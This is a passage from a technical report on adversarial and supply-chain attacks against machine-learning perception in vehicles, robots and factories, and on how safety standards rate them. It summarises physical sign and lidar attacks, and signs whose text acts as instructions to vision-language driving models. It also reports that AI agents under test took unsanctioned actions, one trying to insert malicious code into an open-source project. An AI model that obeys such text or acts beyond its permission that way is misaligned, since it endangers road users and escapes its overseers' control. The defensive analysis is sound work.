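In 2021 ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* reported that no legal, policy or standards framework specifically covered the security of data supply chains. It distinguished adding malicious samples from changing the labels on existing ones, and noted that analysing a model can reveal poisoned data and vice versa. Guidance has since improved. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI data security, which recommends tracking where data came from, checking its integrity with hashes and signing trusted revisions.

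ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, has developers assess how much confidence they need in their software tools. They consider whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or hide one, and how likely they are to notice. A fault in training software could alter a model's weights, and nobody can find the error by reading them. Training software would therefore usually need the strictest of the three confidence levels, and developers would have to qualify it, for example by testing it.

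However, qualification tests are meant to find accidental faults. A tampered framework that adds a penalty only when the blue square is present would behave correctly in any test without the square. These rules also don't apply to a downloaded network if the developers treat it as part of the product rather than as a tool.

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI frameworks and tools, along with principles for training and evaluating models. Clause 11 includes a dataset safety analysis, which would be a natural place to list a labeller who deliberately leaves out bounding boxes, next to one who does so by mistake. The published headings of the two clauses don't mention deliberate tampering, so a manufacturer may have to add it on its own initiative.

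The duty that fits best is in ISO/SAE 21434, which requires a customer and supplier who share cybersecurity work to agree in writing on who does what and what information they exchange. A car maker could use this agreement to require a hash list at every handover, the names of subcontracted labellers, and access to the original images for an audit. But a labelling firm may not consider itself a supplier of vehicle components, and there is nobody to sign the agreement for a free network from a public repository.

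## Attacks tested on real roads and production vehicles

A printed patch or a backdoor causes harm only when a machine acts on the wrong output. Most researchers report only the share of images in which a detector fails, but a safety engineer also needs to know whether the car would have hit anything.

### From a wrong label to a collision

Suppose someone puts an adversarial sticker on a stop sign. Several more things have to go wrong before there is a crash:

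1. The sticker has to work at the distances, angles and light levels at which the car's camera sees it.
2. It has to work in nearly every image. Cars track objects from one image to the next, so a few detections may be enough for the software to register the sign.
3. No other sensor or map corrects the camera.
4. The error has to change what the planner does. The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed.
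5. The error has to last until the car is too close to stop, and the driver has to miss the sign too.
6. Another road user has to be in the way.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traced such chains through 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. It counted 59 attacks on object detection or on the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Researchers had tested only four of these 59 on systems that combine several sensors.

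Ordinary design choices can also stop an attack by accident. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, predicts how other vehicles will move with a neural network that attackers can mislead. But Apollo uses this network only for nearby vehicles on roads without clear lane markings. Apollo makes no prediction for a parked car, so an attack meant to make one seem about to pull out would fail.

Later processing stages can also make an error worse. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software then discarded the car's history, and the prediction of its movement disappeared. In another trial, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the combined camera and lidar system missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. They inserted both errors by hand, so an attacker would still need a way to cause them on a road.

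### Stop signs and a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much of an attack's effect remains at the end of this chain. They printed stop signs with adversarial patterns from earlier research, filmed them beside a real road, and recorded how often four detectors recognized the signs. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. The most effective pattern succeeded against its detector 71% of the time, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

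The detection rates for that pattern explain most of the discrepancy.

| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | About 0% |

The 71% is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, five of which lie beyond 20 m. The detector's miss rate for the ordinary sign, calculated the same way, is 66%. Most of the attack's apparent success therefore comes from distances at which this detector can't detect any stop sign. The pattern made the sign harder to detect only in the last 10 m, when the software was already tracking it. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so it would have to start braking before the pattern had any effect.

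When Wang and colleagues designed new patterns that accounted for the car's braking distance, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The older attacks had failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, a mistake another attacker can correct.

### Early tests on commercial products

By 2019, researchers were testing attacks on products already on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first physical attack demonstrated on a commercial sign reader. Altered speed-limit signs fooled the reader consistently in real driving. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone projected a speed-limit sign in view of a Renault Captur fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance device. The device reported a limit of 90 km/h on a city road where the limit was 30. It ignored most implausible limits, such as 3 or 43 km/h, but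 read a projected 71 as 70.

In these tests the device only misinformed the driver, but *Phantom of the ADAS* describes a Tesla Model X whose autopilot acted on its errors. It stopped the car in the middle of a road because a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital screen. It also braked from 18 to 14 mph for a projected image of a pedestrian.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) hid road signs in printed advertisements, and the sign reader in a Mobileye 630 PRO treated them as real. The paper also describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a halt, although nobody had designed that sign to deceive a car.

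Attacks on lane-keeping have had less testing on the road. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes attacking a production lane-centring system with patches that resemble dirt on the road. In simulation, the patches caused a crash in every run of some scenarios, even with automatic emergency braking. In a real vehicle, the researchers injected a recorded attack into the software instead of driving over a patch.

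### Thirty tests on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on production cars. It reviews six earlier works on printed attacks against sign recognition, of which four tested no commercial system and two tested one car model each.

The team borrowed or rented four cars from popular US brands, all from model year 2023 or 2024, and drove them at 5 mph past altered signs on the roof of an empty car park. The signs carried patterns from three published methods for hiding a sign, each computed on two freely available detectors. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which made 30 combinations of car, sign type, method and detector. The team drove each combination three times.

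Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run. The other two worked on every run, both against stop-sign recognition in the car that could recognize either kind of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the attacker had not used to design the pattern.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains part of this gap. They showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment of the approach, while one who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. If the approach contains $m$ independent opportunities for detection and the attack works at each with probability $x$, then

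$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m\qquad P_{\text{create}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

With five opportunities, an attack that hides a sign 80% of the time at each opportunity hides it for the whole approach 33% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign 20% of the time at each opportunity succeeds at least once 67% of the time.

Wang and colleagues used measured rates for each distance to recalculate the results of the three hiding methods against the detectors they were designed for. The average success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. The new estimates may be too low because the formula treats the moments as independent, while a sticker that works at one moment is likely to work at the next.

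Memory of stop signs can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted all six patterns and the only car the patterns fooled had it. This kind of memory also wouldn't protect pedestrians, who move around, unlike signs.

Low speed also favoured the cars in these tests. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph but about three seconds at 35 mph, so the slow car had far more chances to read the sign. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

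The 6.7% figure also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose which pattern to use. Someone who owns the vulnerable car model could test all six stop-sign patterns, then use the two that work against every car with the same software. By this measure, the published methods completely defeated one of the five sign-reading functions.

### Lasers, mirrors and radar

A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker can interfere with it by sending pulses of their own. Until recently, researchers had done this only at walking pace or in a laboratory, from at most 15 m away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) describes an attack from the roadside, 110 m away, on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. The attack made an object disappear from the lidar data with a success rate of at least 96% until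 the vehicle was 20 m from it, roughly the vehicle's braking distance.

Sato and colleagues then attacked a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it crashed into a mock car. According to their project page, this removal test ran at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The team therefore demonstrated the high-speed attack and the crash separately. The vehicle was a research platform, and the result may not carry over to a production car that also has cameras and radar.

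Lasers can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 m, greater than the width of a typical lane, in real-world tests of three common positioning methods. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where many distinctive surfaces usually help a vehicle recover its position. It also proposes a defence that compares the lidar's position estimate with readings from motion sensors that most autonomous vehicles already have.

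*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that needs no electronics. In controlled outdoor tests, flat mirrors redirected a lidar's beams, creating phantom obstacles or concealing real ones. This disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving behaviour.

Radar is harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues describe transmitters that create false objects or drown out real ones, and passive tags that do the same without power. A transmitted signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object requires a strong signal. In their analysis, the error reaches the planner only if the vehicle relies on radar alone. There appears to be no public test of such an attack on a production car's emergency braking.

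### Signs that give orders

Some experimental vehicles and robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Writing in the scene can then act as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) give an example in *CHAI* in which a driving model correctly stops for people crossing the street, even though someone is holding up a sign that reads "Proceed". When the sign shows the same word in different colours, the model drives on. Their signs succeeded in up to 82% of attempts against this model and in more than 87% with a real robotic vehicle.

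Distance also limits these attacks. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in physical tests, but the rates fell as the distance to the text increased from 1 m to 5 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 m in about a third of a second, so a roadside attacker would need much larger lettering.

The best defence against misleading text depends on whether the machine needs to read. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested 20 misleading texts on a robot that sorts objects, and masking all text in the image stopped every attack. A car can't use that defence because it has to obey real signs. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

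Other experimental systems use one network to plan a path directly from camera images, which removes some of the separate stages that can absorb an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such planners with recorded driving data. For one planner, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a vehicle displays patches that lead the car behind it to a destination the attacker chooses. The researchers demonstrated this in simulation and on a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle.

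### Aircraft and factories

No flight test of an attack on a camera-based landing system seems to be public. The closest work looks for accidental failures. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) used a flight simulator to search for conditions in which such a system would break its landing requirements. A manufacturer could include attacks in this kind of search, such as a pattern painted beside the runway. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to attack among the main challenges for runway detectors. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that research on camera-based landing typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator.

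The public record also contains no field tests of person detectors in factories. The closest case is the sorting robot, which involved objects rather than people. Results from roads would be a poor substitute because the camera in a robot cell is fixed, the light is steady and the worker is only a few metres away. Fewer of the difficulties that make stickers on road signs fail would therefore apply to an adversarial vest.

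### How manufacturers responded

The researchers who projected the phantoms told Security Affairs, a news site, that they had kept Tesla and Mobileye informed from May to October. *Phantom Menace*, a newsletter item on the study, quotes both companies' replies. Mobileye said there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", since its system had recognised an image of a sign. Tesla declined to comment on a car whose internal configuration the researchers had changed, apparently to enable an experimental feature.

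Tesla's objection is reasonable, because customers' cars may behave differently. Mobileye's is weaker, because if a sign reader can accept any picture of a sign and still meet its specification, the specification is flawed.

Tesla took a similar position five years later. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 and ran the video through open-source detectors. The detectors' confidence fluctuated from above 0.9 to below 0.4, mainly in the dark. Tesla thanked the team but said that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program", which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to emergency lights. Feldman and colleagues didn't have access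 to Tesla's own detector, so they can't say whether it has the same weakness.

Tesla may still have investigated, since a bug bounty only determines what a company pays for. But flashing lights are common when driving at night, and an attacker can buy them online. A company that classifies the report as an attack, and then excludes attacks of this kind, could overlook a safety defect that can also appear without an attacker.

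The team that tested the four cars informed all the manufacturers and agreed not to identify the models. This gives the maker of the vulnerable car time to fix it, but owners can't find out whether theirs is affected.

### Rating feasibility and severity

The feasibility rating in ISO/SAE 21434 describes how easily an attack succeeds, so a success rate on single images is the wrong evidence for it. A rating based on the original papers would have been too high for most of the cars in the car-park tests. It could have been too low for the stop-sign reader that two of the six patterns fooled on every run, because one of those patterns came from a method that had worked on unfamiliar detectors less than 20% of the time in its original paper. Manufacturers therefore need to rate each function of each model separately, and to rate attacks that create false signs separately from attacks that hide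 real ones.

The severity of an attack depends on how the car uses the sign reader's output. If the car only displays speed limits, a sign the system misses leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the feature, provided the driver still looks at the road. If the car brakes by itself, a false stop sign can cause a rear-end collision, and a driverless car has no driver to notice a stop sign the system misses. The same sticker attack can therefore need a different severity rating after an update that connects the sign reader to the brakes.

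Software updates also limit how long these results remain valid. The published tests cover a handful of vehicles, and outsiders rarely know which software version they tested or whether the manufacturer has since changed it. Manufacturers do know, and they could repeat the tests before every major software release. Wang and colleagues needed just over two hours per car to test 14 signs with three runs each.

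## Incidents and surveys of practitioners

The attackers in those road tests were researchers who wanted to publish a result, not hurt anyone. Other people have attacked safety systems and machine-learning software in earnest, but in the known cases they broke into computers in fairly ordinary ways and, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to fool a model.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 an attacker broke into a plant in the Middle East and tried to reprogram the controllers that shut it down in an emergency. These controllers form a safety instrumented system, separate from the equipment that runs the process. *Triton (2017)*, an entry in a legal database from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, describes the incident as the first attack on such devices.

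An attacker gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used malware called Triton to reprogram the safety controllers, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The controllers run their application code on redundant processors and check that the copies agree. When that check failed, some controllers went to their safe state, and the process shut down. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the security company Dragos, uses another name for Triton and found that the malware exploited no inherent flaw in the controllers. The attacker could replace the controllers' logic because the workstation was allowed to reprogram them.

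SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives two reasons for attacking a safety system. The attacker may want to force a shutdown, which costs the plant money, or to stop the system from shutting down a process that has become dangerous. The second aim requires something else to go wrong in the plant, either by accident or because the attacker causes it. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports Dragos's view that Triton was a supporting attack within a larger scheme.

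Triton involved no machine learning, but it suggests that some attackers will try to disable safety functions. In the robot cell, an attacker would not need to do anything else to endanger people. A chemical plant may run for months without needing an emergency shutdown, but workers enter the cell every day, so a detector that misses them is immediately dangerous.

Comparing redundant processors worked against Triton because it reveals code that differs between them, but this defence does not carry over to machine-learning detectors. If a supplier delivers a detector with a backdoor, every processor loads the same weights and the comparison finds no difference. It also finds none when a worker walks in wearing an adversarial vest, because every copy of the detector misses the worker.

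### Attacks on machine-learning software

Attackers have also compromised the software that developers use to build models. PyTorch is a widely used framework for training neural networks. Users who installed its nightly test version on Linux with the standard installer, pip, between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious package called torchtriton, which is unrelated to the Triton malware. PyTorch (2022) told these users to remove the nightly version immediately.

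Someone registered the name of a genuine PyTorch component on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and pip installed the public copy by default. The package could read data including usernames, environment variables, and the files in the user's SSH folder, where people keep keys to other computers, according to Bitdefender's *PyTorch identifies malicious dependency in its nightly build*. It sent this information to an outside server. Its creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022).

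The second case is closer to a braking system because it involves the Ultralytics package, which developers use to train and run YOLO detectors, the family that SMIRK uses. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that in December 2024 an attacker got into the project's automated build process and then obtained the token that authorises new releases. Four releases contained malicious code. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the code mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers and that the packages were available for more than 12 hours. Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024) puts downloads of the whole library, not just the four malicious releases, at almost 60 million.

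These releases came from the project's own build process and account, so a customer who checked only the software's publisher would have accepted them.

The torchtriton package collected information, and the Ultralytics attacker wanted free computing power. There seems to be no public report that either altered a model, but both could run arbitrary code on computers where people train neural networks. In experiments by Dunnett and colleagues, an attacker with this access could plant a backdoor far more reliably than with poisoned data alone.

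Even without changing the model, a cryptocurrency miner on the robot cell's vision computer could cause a safety problem, because it would compete with the detector for processing time and could delay the arm's stop. A timer that stops the arm when results arrive late would deal with this. Functional safety engineers already use such timers against accidental delays.

Model files can carry malware because some common formats allow them to contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with such harmful code on Hugging Face, a large public repository. These attacks target the computer that loads the model. Scanning the file for malicious code would not find a backdoor in the weights, which is a different problem.

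A newer case had no human attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, including as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by two models during its tests. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knew of no resulting harm, but a threat analysis that dismisses tampering with open-source software because nobody has a motive would have missed this attempt.

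### No confirmed accident

There appears to be no publicly confirmed accident caused by an adversarial input on a road, in a factory or in the air. One likely reason is that attackers have easier methods. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to attacks optimised against a particular model. The same probably applies to physical attacks, since someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove the sign, which affects human drivers too.

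The other possibility is that such accidents have happened and nobody recognised the cause. Suppose investigators identify an adversarial input in a share $r$ of the accidents that it causes. The chance that $n$ such accidents produce no confirmed case is

$$P_{\text{none}}=(1-r)^n$$

If $r$ is 50%, five accidents would all escape notice only 3% of the time. If $r$ is 5%, even 20 accidents would all escape notice 36% of the time. Nobody knows $r$, but there are reasons to think it is low. The detector's output looks the same whether it missed someone by chance or because of an attacker's pattern, and the attacker can remove the pattern afterwards.

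Triton is a warning that an attack can be mistaken for a fault. When the plant first shut down in June 2017, people took it for a mechanical problem, according to *Triton (malware)*, an encyclopaedia article. Only a second shutdown in August led to the investigation that found the malware. An emergency shutdown is a serious event at an industrial site like this one, and the malware was still there when investigators looked.

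Incident databases can miss attacks that look like accidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) drew on the AI Incident Database, which held 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 and relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. A crash would be recorded as malicious only if one of these contributors suspected an attack. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that AI security incident reporting still lacked practical standards.

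The lack of recorded incidents is fairly good evidence that these attacks are uncommon, but much weaker evidence that a particular plant will never face one. Similarly, there was no known attack on a safety instrumented system before 2017.

### AI tools and feasibility ratings

Attack records can also go out of date quickly. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

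The attackers use agent software that security professionals developed to test their own networks, and combine it with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's assessment that these agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. According to the agency, they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and established security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The agents are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily for now.

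The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

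The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Even so, no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

The attacks and the test did not involve adversarial patches, but they are relevant to the steps that support a patch attack, such as stealing a detector's weights, reaching its training data or adapting published attack code to a new model. Engineers often rate these steps as difficult because they take an expert a long time, and expertise and elapsed time are two of the five factors in the example scoring method of ISO/SAE 21434.

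The table starts from the earlier score for an attacker who works from scratch on a confidential detector and adds two assumptions about how AI tools might help that attacker.

| Factor | No AI tools | AI saves time | AI saves time and replaces some skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
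| Knowledge | Confidential: 7 | Confidential: 7 | Confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 31, very low | 15, medium | 12, high |

For a severe impact, the risk value rises from 2 in the first column to 5 in the last, so a risk that the manufacturer might have retained becomes one it has to treat. These values are assumptions, since there seems to be no published measurement of how long an attacker with AI tools needs to build a working patch for an unfamiliar detector. Copying a published patch was already rated high, so AI tools don't change that rating.

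The security levels in IEC 62443 have a related problem, because they are defined as if an attacker's skill, resources and motivation rise together. If an agent can supply the skill for a few hundred dollars, a poorly funded attacker with a grudge no longer fits level 2. An operator who set a plant's target level based on who would want to attack it may have set it too low.

The parts of a rating that depend on physical access to the plant should stay as they are, because an AI agent can't hang an adversarial vest in the changing room. For the other parts, engineers could record the date and the tools they assumed the attacker had. They would then know which ratings to reopen when a test like the one on Zero Energy is published.

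### What practitioners report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Five of the 28 had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said it "looks futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

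The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose physical adversarial inputs, perhaps because none made cars or drones. None chose attacks on the supply chain or software dependencies either, yet such attacks hit users of PyTorch and Ultralytics a few years later, which suggests that practitioners' fears are a poor guide to what attackers will do.

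The best source on practitioners' encounters with real attacks is an anonymous questionnaire that 139 of them completed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 17.3% said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five of the 139 described an attack on machine learning itself. The other reports were mostly about data breaches and ordinary hacking, or gave too little detail to classify.

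Two of the five practitioners said that image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles had led to dangerous path planning, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the other three cases, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. This is the closest case in these surveys to the malicious labeller in the lane-detection experiments, and the workers needed no knowledge of machine learning to do it.

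Participants who considered evasion irrelevant most often argued that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs. That may be true of a model that processes a company's internal records, but it is false for one that processes images from a street-facing camera, since anyone can walk into view.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey that focused on what outsiders can access. Of the 271 practitioners who responded, 9.2%, or about 25 people, worked for car makers or their suppliers. Only 4.1% of all respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% gave the access needed for a black-box attack. Academic papers therefore often assume more access than attackers have.

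These figures probably understate how exposed a car is to attack. Even if a participant correctly answers that outsiders have no access to the company's model, an attacker could rent the car and drive it past printed signs, as the researchers did in the car park. The survey does support concern about pretrained networks, because 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties.

### Who is responsible for robustness

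The interviews and surveys suggest, though only indirectly, that people tend to expect someone else to deal with adversarial robustness. Many of the security analysts whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that frameworks such as PyTorch already resisted adversarial manipulation. Organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to make it robust. In six replies to the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, participants treated evasion as a real problem but not a security issue; one participant suggested that it might be overfitting, which is a developer's job to fix.

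Some developers may not see security as their job. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a 2023 study of why companies don't defend their models, whose title includes the quotation "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". Participants in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) answered on average 6.6 of 8 questions on machine learning correctly, and most reported having heard of the common attacks, so a lack of general knowledge doesn't seem to be why models go undefended.

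No published survey seems to have asked functional safety engineers who work on cars, aircraft or factories about adversarial inputs. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) comes closest, with interviews that included at least four people in automotive security, but it studied how engineers build security features in general.

The existing samples are also small, and because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities, people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Most of the data date from 2023 or earlier, before agents could break into a hardened network. Nearly all of the data come from individuals describing their own work, which can't reveal a gap between two departments that each believe the other is handling the problem. A study could look for that gap by describing the adversarial vest to the safety engineer,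 the security engineer and the detector's developer at the same company, and asking each separately who would have to fix it.

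## Worked joint analyses and safety cases

Safety and security engineers may each expect the other to deal with an adversarial sticker. One remedy is to have them work through the same analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues tried this for the camera-based perception of a self-driving car, running the safety analysis (HARA) and the security analysis (TARA) side by side on five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, heavy computing needs, opaque decisions, implausible outputs and lack of robustness.

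### HARA and TARA side by side

In this workflow, the team defines the system once for both analyses. For each weakness, it then lists the hazards the weakness could cause and the attacks that could exploit it. The team rates the two lists separately and compares the resulting safety goals with the decisions on attacks.

The hazard from a lack of robustness is that a crafted input causes a wrong classification and then a crash or a missed detection. Pavlitska and colleagues rated controllability C3, the worst value, because a highly automated car can't rely on a driver to take over. Their safety goal is to make the perception models robust against adversarial manipulation of the sensor inputs or the environment. The TARA lists three threats for the same weakness.

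| Threat | Feasibility | Reason | Risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted object in the scene adds noise to the sensor data | Medium | Needs physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
| Manipulated images enter the training data | High | Easy to inject | High | Monitoring of dataset integrity |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | Needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

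The safety goal is the most useful result because ISO 26262 requires engineers to derive requirements from a safety goal and verify them, so the safety team would need evidence of robustness to attack. If the two teams had followed separate procedures, the security team could have retained the same risk without telling anyone. However, the goal doesn't include a numerical value or a threat model.

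Listing hazards and attacks side by side can also suggest attacks that a security engineer might overlook. Pavlitska and colleagues pair the hazard of a late response with an attacker who uses flickering lights to slow the network down. SMIRK's system tests involved no deliberate attempt to slow processing, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds, well within the 100 allowed.

The ratings are weaker. "Easy to inject" describes how an attacker gets images into the data, not whether the attack then works. In experiments by Dunnett and colleagues, poisoned data alone made detectors miss between 1% and 97% of the marked objects. All three threats also get the same risk level, which doesn't help a team decide where to start. Pavlitska and colleagues left the training pipeline out of the analysis on the grounds that network weaknesses don't directly affect it, but that is where a manufacturer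 would have to prevent poisoning.

They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and don't rest on incident data or validation by several experts. This seriously limits reuse of the ratings but matters less for the workflow. A company could have two teams rate the same threats independently. If one team rates the sticker attack highly feasible and the other barely feasible, the company should not use either rating to decide whether to retain the risk.

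According to Pavlitska and colleagues, two earlier studies were narrower in scope. Ghosh and colleagues applied TARA to vehicle perception in 2023, with altered traffic signs as one scenario. In 2024, Grosse and Alahi rated exposure and severity for known attacks on several driving tasks but did not carry out a complete TARA.

### Four joint methods applied to SMIRK

Joint methods are more than a decade old, but they have not become standard practice. A December 2025 guide from the German car industry association (VDA, 2025) lists 15 methods of analysis, none of which is a joint safety and security method. HARA, TARA and STPA (a method based on control loops) have separate entries.

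SAHARA, which Macher and colleagues published in 2015, adds a rule to the HARA for handing security threats to the safety team. Engineers collect threats under headings such as spoofing and tampering, then score each for the resources and know-how it requires and the harm it could do. The rule covers any threat that could kill someone, such as a printed patch that hides a pedestrian from SMIRK. But the safety team then rates the missed pedestrian as before, because an ASIL doesn't depend on the cause. The team still has no measure of how easily a patch fools the detector.

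FMVEA, from Schmittner and colleagues in 2014, extends failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways in which each component can fail. Engineers add deliberate causes to the accidental ones. Part of the table for SMIRK might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector | Misses a person | The person is partly hidden | Printed patch | No braking |
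| Anomaly detector | Rejects an image of a real person | Unfamiliar clothing | Pattern designed to look unfamiliar | No braking |
| Radar | Reports no object | Weak reflection | Jamming | No braking |

The row for the anomaly detector describes an attack on the safeguard itself. The attacker only has to make the person look strange, without hiding the person from the network.

Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* objects to using FMEA for AI at all, arguing that methods that assume failures are random don't uncover the design problems that cause systematic ones. The objection is convincing for failure rates, but an FMEA table is still useful as a checklist. A bigger drawback is that each row covers one component, so engineers can easily overlook a pattern that affects both the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector.

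STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson introduced in 2013, extends STPA to cover attacks. Engineers draw the system as a control loop and look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation. In SMIRK, one danger is that the software sends no brake signal while a pedestrian is in the car's path. The engineers then work backwards to the possible causes: a missed detection, a rejected image or a missing radar object. They don't have to decide first whether the cause is a fault or an attack, so the sticker can't be left out for fitting neither category. STPA-Sec doesn't rate the scenarios, however, so the team needs another way to decide how much evidence each one requires.

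Bloomfield and colleagues proposed security-informed safety cases in 2013. Engineers check how an attacker could undermine each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in a safety case. SMIRK's claim to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m relies on test images and assumes that people on the road will look like those in the images. An adversarial patch breaks that assumption, so the claim needs either the qualification "if nobody interferes" or results from tests with patches. This method is probably the most laborious of the four, but it shows most directly which evidence is missing.

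### What SMIRK's safety case contains

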